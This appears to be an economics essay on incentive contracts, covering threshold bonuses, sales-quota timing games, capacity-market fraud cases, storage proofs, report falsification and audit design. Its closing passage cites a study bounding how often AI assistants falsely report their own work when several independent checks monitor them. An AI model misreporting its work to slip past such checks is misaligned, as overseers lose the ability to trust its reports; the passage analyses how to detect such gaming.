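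Many executive bonus plans also have an upper limit, beyond which the bonus stops growing. In the typical plan that Jensen describes, the bonus starts at about 80 per cent of the budgeted result and stops rising at about 120 per cent. A manager close to the upper limit gains by delaying revenue until next year. Jensen's best evidence on how much output is lost when people hold back comes from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded his own and his colleagues' output. Roy estimated in 1952 that output would have been 33 to 150 per cent higher if the workers had stopped restricting it. Jensen believes that removing such schemes could raise productivity by 50 to 100 per cent wherever they exist, but one workshop is weak evidence for such a general claim.

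### The argument for a straight line

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave a theoretical case for steady pay in 1987, four years before their work on multiple tasks. In their model, an agent works over a period, watches its own progress and adjusts its effort as it goes. The principal pays at the end. The best contract turns out to be a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of total output, under these assumptions:

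- The agent's dislike of risk does not depend on how much it has already earned.
- The agent's effort has a cost equivalent to a sum of money.
- Effort raises average output without changing how much output varies, and every day offers the same opportunities.
- No floor limits how little the agent can receive.

Under these assumptions, the best way to motivate the agent in the second week does not depend on how the first week went. The reward for another unit should therefore be the same every day, whatever the count so far, so total pay rises in a straight line with the count. A bonus at 100 instead gives the depot a very large incentive when its count is 99 and none after it passes 100.

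James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a rule with only two levels of pay, divided by an output threshold, can come arbitrarily close to the ideal when the agent chooses its effort once. Extremely low output is far more likely from an idle agent than from a diligent one, so a severe enough penalty for it deters idleness and almost never falls on an agent that worked. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes Holmstrom and Milgrom's reply that the principal would need "very precise knowledge" of the agent's preferences, beliefs and technology. Small mistakes about these can make the rule perform badly.

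Jensen wants companies to make pay linear, keeping budgets for planning but removing them from pay and promotion. Under linear pay, a manager who sells 100 units earns the same whether the target was 80 or 120, so he gains nothing by arguing for a low target. A sale is also worth the same to him this month or next, apart from interest. As an example of the harm from target-based pay, Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage company who forecast far too little demand so that he could easily beat his target. The operations staff believed him, and his whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

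Jensen objects to bends as well as jumps in the line relating pay to performance. In January 2001, Chrysler began paying its dealers bonuses based on the percentage of a monthly sales target they reached. A dealer earned no bonus below about 75 per cent of the target, $150 a vehicle from there to 99 per cent, $250 from 100 to 110 per cent and $500 above that. If each rate applied to every vehicle sold that month, a dealer with a monthly target of 100 would earn $50,000 by selling 100 vehicles in each of two months, but $70,250 by selling 85 in one and 115 in the other.

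In April, Chrysler's sales fell by 18 per cent, while sales across the industry fell by about 10 per cent. Jensen thinks that dealers who expected to miss the April target put off sales until May and lost some of them. Chrysler's chief executive said that dealers had found the scheme hard to understand, and one dealer said that those who were missing the target had ordered fewer cars. All three explanations fit the figures, but they only need to account for the gap of about 8 percentage points between Chrysler and the industry, not the whole fall. Chrysler soon gave dealers two extra months to make up for a missed target.

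A straight-line payoff does not remove every motive for gaming. An invented repair still earns 0.2, and the ratchet effect returns if head office moves the line after a good year. Goals can also lead people to misreport their results when no money is at stake. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer and others, cited by Jensen, participants who narrowly missed a goal lied about their performance 48 per cent of the time when they had a bonus to gain and 35 per cent of the time when they did not. Participants asked only to do their best lied 15 per cent of the time.

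Jensen's remedy, like any plain piece rate, also doesn't reward the promise. The Soviet formula with three coefficients does reward an accurate forecast, but its pay rate per machine changes at the promised number. A depot with a surplus this month and a likely shortage next month therefore has a reason to carry machines over, although the amount at stake per machine is far smaller than a lump sum of 20.

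### Sales teams and their deadlines

Salespeople often work under quotas, and they can influence when a customer signs. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of this timing in the revenues of US manufacturing firms from 1985 to 1992. Firms end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of a bonus deadline from that of Christmas or summer. He found that sales were higher at the end of the financial year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle.

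Revenue figures alone cannot show whether salespeople worked harder before the deadline or only changed the timing of orders. In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, an earlier version of the research, Oyer (1995) found that average prices fell substantially towards the end of the financial year in many industries, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern in revenue. The size of the effect also varied with product type, distribution method and sales staff turnover. Oyer concluded that the results fit a model in which all salespeople can vary their effort over the year but only some can change the timing of a purchase.

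Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of business software that paid accelerating commissions, which rise as a percentage as the salesperson's total sales grow. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each (Kwak 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*).

Under such a plan, a salesperson's pay depends on when her deals close. Suppose the commission is 5 per cent on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 15 per cent after that. If she closes four average deals of $350,000 each, she earns $70,000 when they fall in separate quarters and $160,000 when they all fall in the same one. Now suppose she has already passed $500,000 this quarter and a customer plans to sign an average deal next quarter, when it would earn her 5 per cent, or $17,500. If she offers a further 20 per cent off for signing now,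 the price falls to $280,000 and she earns 15 per cent of that, or $42,000. The vendor loses $70,000 on a sale it would have made anyway.

For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much the discount increased with the incentive to close when they did. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing paid them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $21,000 to $28,000 on an average deal.

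A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry objected that salespeople need approval for large discounts, and that the main cause of the discounting is executives chasing their own quarterly numbers. Pressure from executives probably explains part of the general rush at the end of a quarter. It explains less well why discounts varied with how much each salesperson stood to gain from closing the deal, since executives want every deal signed before the deadline.

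Larkin's figure measures the cost of the timing games but not any extra sales the commissions produced. Steenburgh (2008) found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder and had less effect on the timing of their orders. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu studied small retail teams. The teams' average sales were higher on days when a bonus was within reach, and unusually many teams finished right at the bonus threshold. Teams also tended to finish at points where the commission rate rose, although a team that cared only about money would have kept going to earn the higher rate. Kuhn and Yu argue that these points were motivating in themselves. Shop assistants who serve whoever walks in also have less control over timing than someone who negotiates a software contract for months.

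In a review that Jensen quotes, Edwin Locke counted more than 500 studies of goals, about 90 per cent of which found that goals improved performance. One survey of studies in real organisations found an average gain of 16 per cent. Jensen answers that short experiments leave participants little time to discover ways of gaming, and that few studies measure the damage to planning. A target is worth having only if the gain in performance outweighs the combined harm from gaming and poorer planning. Jensen guesses that it usually does not, but concedes that good statistical evidence was lacking.

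Some of the damage occurs among managers. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to examine sales managers who were close to a quota. These managers had an unusual incentive to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this personal interest explained 13 to 15 per cent of those decisions.

The way a company presents a bonus can matter too. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed the target. The amounts at stake were the same as for dealerships paid afterwards, but prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, or $45 million over four months. Pierce attributes the loss at least partly to a stronger incentive to game.

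### When a threshold is worth its cost

A threshold can be the cheapest way to motivate a depot that head office cannot fine. Suppose that working hard costs the depot 4.2 and changes its chances as follows:

| Machines returned | Chance without hard work | Chance with hard work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 10% |
| 80 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 20% | 60% |

Hard work raises average output from 76 machines to 90, so a constant rate of pay must reach 0.3 a machine to make the work worthwhile for the depot. Head office then pays an average of 27. Charging the depot a fixed fee of 22.8 would reduce the net cost to 4.2, but the depot would owe 4.8 after a month with 60 machines. If the depot cannot pay, head office could start paying at the sixty-first machine, at an average cost of 9. A lump sum of 10.5 at 100 machines motivates the same work for an average of 6.3. The lump sum costs less because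 head office pays only for the result that best distinguishes hard work from idleness. *A theory of sales quotas with limited liability and rent sharing* (Oyer, 2000) later developed a theory of quotas based on this kind of limit on losses.

The depot still keeps 2.1 more than its work costs. Rasmusen (2005) uses a textbook example in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* to show that a principal may willingly pay such a surplus. An executive's hard work raises the chance of a profit of 400 from 50 to 90 per cent. The executive receives 25 for success and nothing for failure, which leaves 12.5 on average after the cost of effort, compared with 5 in another job. The corporation earns an average of 337.5, compared with 195 if it paid for an executive who did not try.

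This saving depends on head office knowing what the depot can do. Suppose the depot also has a reckless method that takes no effort and produces 100 machines 30 per cent of the time and 60 otherwise, an average of only 72. Under the lump-sum rule, this method earns the depot 3.15, more than the 2.1 left after hard work, so the depot chooses it. Under steady pay of 0.3, the depot would earn less from the reckless method than from ordinary idling, so it would never use it. Ederer and colleagues cite a similar general result by Carroll (2015), that a linear contract is best if the principal cannot fine the agent, knows only some of the actions open to it, and judges contracts by their worst outcome.

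Liu and colleagues view bonuses more favourably for their engineers. If a company instead gives engineers a share of each feature's long-term value, but can recover only a limited sum from them for a harmful feature, they share fully in the gains and only partly in the losses. They may then test features that are likely to do harm. In the earlier example, a launch bonus of 10 would avoid this. A worthless feature would earn the engineer 0.25 on average, less than the 1 it costs to test, while a feature good enough to pass half the time would earn 5. Liu and colleagues compare contracts by the share of the best possible profit that each guarantees, whatever the engineer privately knows. By this measure, the best mix of bonus and value share is a bonus alone when the likely alternative to a valuable feature is one with no effect.

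A threshold also makes sense when a partial result has no value. Suppose the company cannot open a new production line with fewer than 100 machines. The hundredth repair is then worth far more than the others, and a depot that works through the night to finish it serves the company as well as itself. Giving up at 70 on the last day does no harm either, if the machines are useless until the line opens. Head office can safely pay at a threshold here because the value jumps at the same number as the pay. If the depot chooses its own threshold, it will rarely match the number at which the value jumps.

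### Hiding the line or the weights

Head office could make a lump sum work like steady pay by setting the threshold at random at the end of the month. Suppose it draws a number between 50 and 150 and pays 20 if the count has reached it. Within that range, each repair raises the chance of the bonus by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 on average, so the next repair is worth no more to a depot at 99 than at any other count in the range.

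Ederer and colleagues examine a different kind of secrecy, in which the agent knows what the principal will measure but not how much each measure will count. Suppose some depots find belts easier to repair, others find gearboxes easier, and only the depot knows which. The company wants a balance of both, but if it publishes equal rates, each depot repairs only the kind it finds easier. A depot that finds gearboxes 25 per cent harder will do both only if gearboxes pay 25 per cent more, but those terms appeal even more to a depot that finds gearboxes easier, which will then repair only gearboxes. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear rates can get both types of depot to do both kinds of work.

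Their alternative is a coin toss like the one for the depot's ten spare hours, except that both kinds of repair earn something. Suppose that one kind will earn 3 per unit of effort and the other 1.5, with equal odds of which is which. In the model, the gap between effort on the easier and harder kinds is

ln[(λ − *k*)/(1 − *k*λ)] / [*r*β(1 − *k*)],

where λ is the relative cost of the harder kind, β the higher rate, *k* the lower rate as a fraction of the higher, and *r* the depot's aversion to risk. With λ at 1.25 and *r* at 1, the depot puts about 1.15 units into the easier repairs and 0.68 into the harder ones. If *r* is 2, the figures move to 1.02 and 0.79. If *r* is only 0.2, the depot does no harder repairs at all and the coin toss achieves nothing.

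Head office must compensate depots for the extra risk of an opaque rule. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published linear rule does better if head office knows which repairs each depot finds easier, if depots are not averse enough to risk, or if the company values balance too little to justify the extra effort it requires from depots. Opacity does best when depots only slightly prefer one task to the other, when they are very averse to risk and the counts are accurate, or when the errors in the two counts tend to move together. In extreme versions of these cases, head office does almost as well as if it knew every depot's preference.

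The comparison covers only rules that are linear after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published contract could match the coin toss at lower cost, but think agents would struggle to understand it. They also find that head office does not have to commit to a fair coin. If it waits to see the results and then picks the rates that cost it less, the depot expects to be paid less for whichever repairs it has favoured, and so divides its effort more evenly.

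Secrecy would also make a promise under the three-coefficient formula hard to interpret. If head office hid the coefficients, a promise of 88 might come from a cautious depot that expects 100 or a bold one that expects 90.

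## Promises without the means to keep them

A buyer can check at the end of the month whether a depot has made the 40 repairs it promised, but some buyers pay for an obligation long before they can find out whether the seller can keep it. A grid operator pays a power station to stand ready for an emergency, and a business pays a storage company to hold backup copies of its files. Until the emergency comes or the original files are lost, the buyer can't easily tell whether the seller has the generator or the copies it is being paid for.

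Suppose a grid operator pays 100 a year for each unit of standby capacity and calls on it in one year out of ten. An honest seller spends 80 a year keeping a generator in working order. A seller with no generator spends nothing and fails whenever the operator calls. If the penalty for each failure is *F*, this seller's expected profit is 100 − 0.1*F* a year. The empty promise is therefore profitable until the penalty reaches 1,000, which equals the ten payments the seller collects on average by the time of the first call.

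Honest sellers sometimes fail too. If the generator fails to start 5 per cent of the time, its owner pays the penalty with a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 a year, or about once in 200 years. A penalty of 1,000 then costs the owner an average of 5 a year and leaves a profit of 15.

These sums assume that the seller can pay. If a company owns nothing except a deposit of 500, it cannot lose more than 500, whatever penalty the contract names. With no generator, its expected loss is 50 a year and its expected profit is 50, so it enters the market:

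| Most the seller can lose | Yearly profit with a generator | Yearly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0 |

With only 500 at stake, even a seller that owns a generator would earn more by not maintaining it. It prefers to maintain the generator once it has about 842 to lose. If the operator buys capacity at auction, the seller with no generator can also undercut the honest one, because it makes money at any price above 50, while the honest seller needs at least 82.5.

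The law has sometimes dealt with limited liability by adding non-monetary punishments. Rasmusen describes a nineteenth-century draft of the Indian penal code that made it a crime to break a contract to carry passengers. Rasmusen gives the example of palanquin-bearers who abandoned a traveller in a desolate region and were too poor to pay damages.

### Deposits, delayed payment and tests

The operator can require a deposit of 1,000 from every seller. This removes the profit from an empty promise, but honest sellers have to raise the money. Suppose an honest seller makes 15 a year before the cost of funding the deposit. A large firm whose funding cost is 1 per cent a year, after the interest the deposit earns, pays 10 and keeps 5. A small firm that borrows at a net cost of 8 per cent pays 80 and loses 65, so it stays out, however good its generator is.

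A surety company can guarantee the sum instead. According to Rasmusen, sureties generally guaranteed a contractor for 5 to 20 times its net worth and charged 0.6 per cent of the bond each year. At that rate, a bond of 1,000 would cost the honest seller 6 a year, but the seller would need a net worth of 50 to 200 to get one. The surety also has a reason to check that the generator exists.

Delaying payment takes less cash from the seller at the start than a deposit does. Suppose the operator holds back ten years of payments and cancels them all if the seller ever fails. A seller with no generator gets through ten years without a call 35 per cent of the time, so its average income falls from 1,000 to 349. It still profits on average, because it has spent nothing and at worst receives nothing. The honest seller has to finance 800 of maintenance before it receives any income, which is hard for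 the same small firms that could not afford the deposit.

A test before the contract starts would keep out a seller with no generator, unless it can rent one for the day. If the rental costs 20 and the deposit is 500, the seller still makes 30 a year. Unannounced tests during the year are harder to prepare for. If they raise the yearly chance of a call from 0.1 to 0.2, a penalty of 500 is enough, and the deposit covers it. The honest seller's expected penalty is still 5, but it risks half as much money. But each test uses fuel, and a factory that has promised to cut its power use has to stop work to prove that it can.

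Software can collect a penalty automatically. *Specifying and Monitoring Market Mechanisms Using Rights and Obligations* (Michael, Parkes and Pfeffer, 2005) describes a language in which each obligation has three parts: a condition that satisfies it, a condition that violates it, and a punishment that the system carries out if it is violated. For example, Alice must bring her bank balance above $1,000 by the end of the year or lose $100 from her account. Automatic collection avoids a lawsuit, but it fails if the account is empty. The system also allows all-or-nothing exchanges, in which, for example, an apple and a dollar change hands together or not at all. These exchanges need no deposit, but a standby seller cannot use them because it has nothing to hand over until it is called on.

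An agent with no money may still have future income to lose. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) simulated teams of software agents that could abandon assigned tasks for better-paid outside work. Agents with higher scores received more valuable tasks. Under one policy, an agent's score fell by 1 for each abandoned task that a teammate could take over and by 5 for each task left undone. The effect of past defaults halved every week. Less responsible agents gained only slightly at their teammates' expense.

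The agents in these simulations could not leave the team, so a bad score always hurt them. But a standby seller can disappear after its first failure. Barring it from future auctions would do little harm if it has already collected ten payments without providing anything in return.

### When breaking a promise does more good than keeping it

A higher penalty is not always better. Suppose a missing unit of capacity costs the operator's customers 1,200. On the day of the call, a hospital whose own supply has failed stands to lose 2,000 and offers the seller 1,600 for the unit. If the penalty is 1,200, the seller accepts, pays the penalty and keeps 400. The hospital is also 400 better off, and the customers are no worse off if they receive the penalty. Economists call this an efficient breach, because the gains exceed the harm.

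If the penalty is 3,000, the seller refuses the hospital, and a possible gain of 800 is lost. The parties could still negotiate a release, but they may not manage it during an emergency. If the penalty is 500, the seller would accept 600 from a buyer who stands to lose 700, even though the original customers lose 1,200. If the penalty equals the harm, the seller compares the new offer with what the original customers would lose.

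Too high a penalty can also make sellers overspend on reliability. Suppose the honest seller could prevent all failures by spending another 10 a year. This would save customers an average of only 6 a year, so it is not worth doing. But with a penalty of 3,000, it would save the seller 15 a year in expected penalties, so the seller spends the money.

In this example, a penalty of 1,200 also deters the seller with no generator, if that seller can pay it. Standby capacity is worth 100 a year only if doing without it causes an expected loss of at least 100, so a penalty equal to the harm takes away at least what an empty promise earns. A seller that never had a generator also cannot claim efficient breach, since it has not moved any power to a better use.

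### Contracts with a fee for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied contracts between software agents in which either side may withdraw by paying the other a fixed fee agreed in advance. They call this levelled commitment because the size of the fees determines how firmly the contract binds.

The parties could instead write down what should happen in every possible future event. Sandholm and Lesser object that people do not foresee every event, that the list grows very quickly when events can combine, and that a party may lie about an event that only it observes. With exit fees, each side can act on what it knows without having to prove it.

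In the main example, a buyer needs one task done and a seller has time for one task. Both expect other offers before the work begins. The buyer's best alternative price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. No fully binding price can satisfy both, because the buyer expects to pay only 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn 55.

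A contract at a price of 52.5 becomes attractive to both sides if the buyer can leave for a fee of 30 and the seller for a fee of 20. Including fees and outside offers, the buyer then pays about 45.8 on average and the seller earns about 61.7. They share the gain that arises because either can leave for a much better offer.

In this version the seller has to decide first, and it leaves only for outside offers above about 87, although any offer above 72.5 would cover the fee and beat the contract price. It waits because the buyer will leave if its own alternative costs less than 22.5, and the seller would then collect 30 and still be free to take the outside offer. With an outside offer of 80, for example, the seller gets 60 by leaving and an average of 65.4 by staying (0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5).

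When both sides decide at the same time, each may wait for the other. Suppose a factory has agreed to pay a depot 50 for a repair, and either can withdraw for a fee of 10. The factory then finds a workshop that charges 35, and the depot finds a customer who pays 65:

| | Depot stays | Depot withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Factory stays | Factory pays 50, depot earns 50 | Factory pays 25, depot earns 55 |
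| Factory withdraws | Factory pays 45, depot earns 75 | Factory pays 35, depot earns 65 |

Each side does 5 better by withdrawing if the other stays, but 10 better by staying if the other withdraws. Withdrawing is therefore better only if a side thinks the chance of the other withdrawing is below one in three. If both think the chance is even, both stay, and each ends up 15 worse off than if they had cancelled together. Making the depot decide first would solve the problem here, if the depot knows about the factory's offer. The depot would stay, and the factory would then pay to leave.

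Sandholm and Lesser prove that exit fees can still benefit both sides despite such waiting. If outside offers have known limits, high enough fees reproduce a binding contract, so the best levelled contract is never worse than a binding one. But badly chosen fees can spoil the deal. In the example at 52.5, if the buyer's fee is so high that the buyer never leaves, the seller's fee has to be between 2.5 and about 34. A lower fee lets the seller leave too cheaply, and a higher one gives it too little freedom to make up for the low price.

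The model assumes that both sides know the odds of each outside offer and can afford the fees. For standby capacity, a seller who withdraws also has to refund the payment and pay the exit fee on top. Otherwise, if the operator pays 100 in January and lets sellers leave for 60, a seller with no generator can take the money, withdraw the next day and keep 40.

If sellers must refund their full payment to withdraw, the withdrawal fee has to be small enough that an honest seller will still do so. Suppose a generator breaks down for good in January and the penalty for failing a call is 1,200. The owner expects to lose 120 by not reporting the breakdown, so it will withdraw and return the 100 it was paid if the fee is below 20. The operator then has time to find a replacement.

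### Electricity capacity that was not there

Capacity markets pay suppliers for committing to have enough power available in future, as National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) explains. A seller can offer a power station or a promise to reduce demand. A seller may need little to enter such a market. Ketchup Caddy entered one, although Philip Mango had originally created the company to sell a car accessory.

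FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) describes how Ketchup Caddy sold demand reductions to MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, from 2019 to 2021. MISO required each enrolled electricity user to be able to cut its demand to an agreed level, hold it there for four hours and respond to at least the first five calls in a year. Ketchup Caddy's supposed customers did not know it had enrolled them. Philip Mango ran the company, and his partner, a programmer, had written a tool that collected the customers' data from a utility's website.

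MISO did ask for a deposit and a test. The deposit was a letter of credit for about $229,000, which Mango said was the amount needed to offer up to 400 megawatts. The two owners' profits came to about $1.03 million, so they would have been roughly $800,000 ahead even if MISO had seized the whole deposit. MISO's rules at first accepted a "mock test" in which no one had to reduce demand. The programmer searched the records for times when a customer's use had happened to drop, and the company submitted graphs of these drops as evidence of the customer's ability to cut demand. Mango admitted knowing that the customers would not respond to a call.

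MISO also paid every week, and the company regularly passed the money on to its owners. The company sold 211 megawatts in the first auction, 303 in the second and 372 in the third, before MISO removed it in October 2021. The market's independent monitor recalculated the auctions without these offers and found that other suppliers would have earned $17.6 million more. Honest competitors lost about 17 times what the owners gained, because the false offers lowered the price for everyone.

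FERC imposed penalties of $25 million on the company and $1.5 million on Mango, and ordered him to return $506,502. His partner had already settled and returned $525,452. Neither Mango nor the company answered the charges, so FERC treated the allegations as admitted. The penalty on Mango himself is important because a company that has paid its income out to its owners is unlikely to have $25 million.

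A far larger case followed in April 2026, when FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. The company had paid retailers and manufacturers tiny sums, often less than a penny, for sales data on energy-efficient products. It then sold the products' energy savings as capacity, including more than 20 gigawatts to PJM, the grid operator for 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. FERC found that the company had neither produced the savings nor gained control of them.

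PJM's penalties for poor performance did not stop this. In an emergency, PJM charges suppliers that deliver less than they promised and shares the money among those that deliver more. Suppose one power station falls 40 units short and pays 5 for each, while another delivers 20 extra units and collects the 200. If a third seller claims 20 extra units on paper, it takes half of that money. American Efficient received about $26.9 million for "overperformance" during a winter storm in late 2022. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, wrote that this money belonged to generators that had really exceeded their commitments. A steep penalty can thus fund payments to a seller with no capacity of its own if the operator also relies on paperwork to measure delivery.

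American Efficient argues that FERC misunderstood its contracts and methods, and says PJM approved its participation more than 30 times, according to Carolina Journal. FERC's order is not a final court judgment. If a company does not pay within 60 days, the law requires FERC to sue in federal district court (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

In July 2026, American Efficient filed for bankruptcy. INDY Week reports assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of $1.4 billion. Even $10 million would cover less than 1 per cent of the sum FERC ordered. The affiliates may be able to pay more, but a deposit held from the start would not have depended on how much money was left ten years later.

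PJM has since drawn up a plan to buy new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, sellers would pay charges if they failed to start operating on time, and those offering demand reductions would need customers committed for the full term. The second rule would exclude a seller like Ketchup Caddy if PJM checked the commitments.

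PJM also wanted security from the buying utilities to ensure that they would pay. It proposed $1.5 million per megawatt, or about $10.2 billion if it bought the full 6,831 megawatts it was seeking. In September 2026, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it until the end of February 2027. FERC was concerned, among other things, that PJM had not justified this figure and had given the utilities too little flexibility.

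### Proofs of storage

Storage networks can test a promise far more often than a grid operator can. A customer may not ask for its files for years, but an automated check can require the provider to prove every day that it holds randomly chosen pieces of them. A provider that has deleted a tenth of a file has a 90 per cent chance of passing a check on one piece, but only a 12 per cent chance on 20. The provider cannot expect to collect payment for years before anyone notices, so a much smaller deposit is enough to deter it.

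Filecoin, a network that pays for storage in its own digital currency, requires providers to pledge collateral and regularly submit proofs that they are storing the data. Providers lose money when they fail to submit these proofs. The network also makes them encode each copy through a slow process, so that a provider who deletes a copy cannot rebuild it in time for the next check.

These proofs show that a provider holds some data, but not that anybody wants it. Providers receive newly issued currency from Filecoin according to the storage they commit, in addition to customers' fees, and they can fill that space with random data. To encourage useful storage, the network gives ten times the weight to data that approved reviewers accept as coming from real clients. This also gives providers a reason to invent clients. Suppose a unit of space costs 0.5 to run and earns 0.2 when it holds random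 data and 2 when it holds approved data. A provider would lose 0.3 by storing random data openly, but would make 1.5 by passing it off as a client's files.

Collateral in the network's own currency has a further weakness, because it loses value when the currency does. Suppose a provider earns 100 a year, spends 80 on electricity and equipment, and has pledged collateral worth 60. If the currency halves in value, the provider earns only 50 and loses 30 a year by continuing. Leaving would forfeit collateral now worth 30, so a provider with more than a year left on its commitment would lose less by abandoning the data.

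## False reports of fulfilment and the checks on them

A storage network can demand a proof that is hard to produce without the stored data. Head office can check only the depot's log, and anyone who can write in the log can add a false entry for a machine.

### How much padding to expect

Falsifying a log usually takes some effort. The manager has to invent serial numbers, win over the clerk and prepare a story for anyone who asks where a machine went. Suppose the depot's real output is *a* and it adds *m* false units, so that it reports *a* + *m*. Real work costs it *a*²/2 and padding costs it *km*²/2, where a higher *k* means that falsifying is harder. Head office pays *b* for each reported unit and values each real unit at 1. The best rate follows in four steps:

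1. Another real unit earns the depot *b* and costs it *a*, so it works until *a* = *b*.
2. Another false unit earns *b* and costs *km*, so it pads until *m* = *b*/*k*.
3. Head office can offset what it expects to pay for padding by lowering the fixed part of the depot's pay. The surplus is therefore the value of real work minus the cost of both activities, or *b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*).
4. This is largest when *b* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

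| Difficulty of falsifying (*k*) | Best rate | Real output | Padding | False share of the report | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.45 |

If falsifying were impossible, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus 0.5. With *k* at 1, half the report is false even under the best contract. The first few false units cost almost nothing to invent in this model, so any rate high enough to motivate work also motivates some cheating. Head office could end the padding by paying nothing per unit, but the depot would then stop working too. Halving the rate to 0.25 would halve both padding and real output, and reduce the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.19.

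The false share of the report is 1/(*k* + 1) at every rate. If head office knows *k*, it can correct the report, for instance by halving it when *k* is 1, so nobody is deceived, though the depot still wastes effort on the padding. The reports become misleading when *k* differs between depots. At a rate of 0.5, a depot with *k* at 1 and a depot with *k* at 3 both produce 0.5, but the first reports 1 and the second reports 0.67. If head office promotes the manager with the higher figure, it promotes the one who padded the report more.

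Having agents advertise their obligations does not solve the problem of false reports. Under the Soviet bonus formula, a depot that knows what it will report does best by announcing exactly that amount. With β at 0.75 and *k* at 3, it promises 1, produces 0.75 and logs 1, so its promise accurately predicts its log but not its output.

Sometimes a contract can remove the motive to falsify. In 1989, the economists Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg studied an agent who privately observes its income, shares the risk with a principal and can disguise the income at a cost. They examined when the best available contract is falsification-proof, meaning that the agent never gains by disguising its income. This is the case in the depot model if, for example, each false unit carries an extra cost of 0.6, perhaps because a clerk wants a bribe for every entry, and *k* is still 1. The depot then has no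 reason to pad at any rate up to 0.6, and head office does best to pay exactly 0.6, which gives a surplus of 0.42.

If the bribe is only 0.4, a falsification-proof rate of 0.4 gives a surplus of 0.32. Raising the rate to 0.5 makes one-sixth of the report false but increases the surplus to 0.33, because the extra real work is worth more than the falsification wastes. Preventing all falsification is therefore best when even the first lie is expensive, but not when the first lie is cheap and further lies are harder.

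### The chance of being caught

Head office can make lying less profitable by checking some of the reports. Suppose a false report would earn the depot 10, and head office catches one false report in ten and refuses to pay for it. The depot then earns 9 on average from each false report. A fine of 90 for each one caught would reduce that average to zero.

If *G* is the gain and *p* the chance of detection, the fine must be at least

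*F* = *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 1% | 990 |

Under the formula, head office can save money by auditing rarely and threatening a very large fine, but only if the depot could pay it. A depot that can lose at most 30, including any deposit, will be deterred only if head office catches at least a quarter of false reports. Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn 2 per cent of the honest reports they check. With audits of one report in ten and a fine of 90, an honest depot loses 100, counting the lost payment, once in 500 reports. With audits of one in a hundred and a fine of 990, it loses 1,000 once in 5,000 reports. The average loss is the same, but a small depot might not survive losing 1,000 at once.

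The fine also has to rise with the gain from a false report, which jumps when a lump sum depends on the last few units reported. If one invented repair secures a bonus of 20, a 10 per cent chance of detection requires a fine of 180. Head office can set a lower fine if it checks reports just above a target more often than the rest.

### Auditing people who seem honest

These calculations assume that head office will carry out its audits. Suppose each audit costs 2 and always reveals the truth. Head office would deter every false report, for about 0.2 per report, by auditing slightly more than one report in ten and fining liars 90. But if every report is honest, the audits find nothing, so head office is tempted to save money by skipping them, and the depots may notice.

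If head office is not bound to carry out its audits, some depots will cheat and head office will check some reports. Suppose head office saves the payment of 10 when it catches a false report, and the fine goes to the state. An audit is then worth its cost only if at least one report in five is false. As long as enough depots have failures to hide, one report in five will be false, and head office will audit one in ten, which leaves those depots indifferent between lying and honesty. Head office loses an average of 2 per report, ten times what it would have cost to prevent the lies.

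Letting head office keep the fines would make each false report it discovered worth 100, so an audit would cover its cost if one report in 50 were false. But it would also give head office a reason to label honest reports false. A safer remedy is to give an outside body a fixed budget and a published audit rate, so that nobody can save money by cancelling audits when reports look honest.

### Several checks and a shared blind spot

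Cheap checks can be combined if each catches some of what the others miss. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a bound for AI assistants that report on their own work. If check *k* catches a false claim with probability *s*ₖ, and the checks are independent, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ).

By Su's theorem, the gaming rate is at most the product of the checks' miss rates, provided that a detected false claim is unprofitable. Three checks that each catch half of all false claims would leave 12.5 per cent undetected. Two checks that each catch 70 per cent would leave 9 per cent, slightly less than the 10 per cent left by one check that catches 90 per cent.

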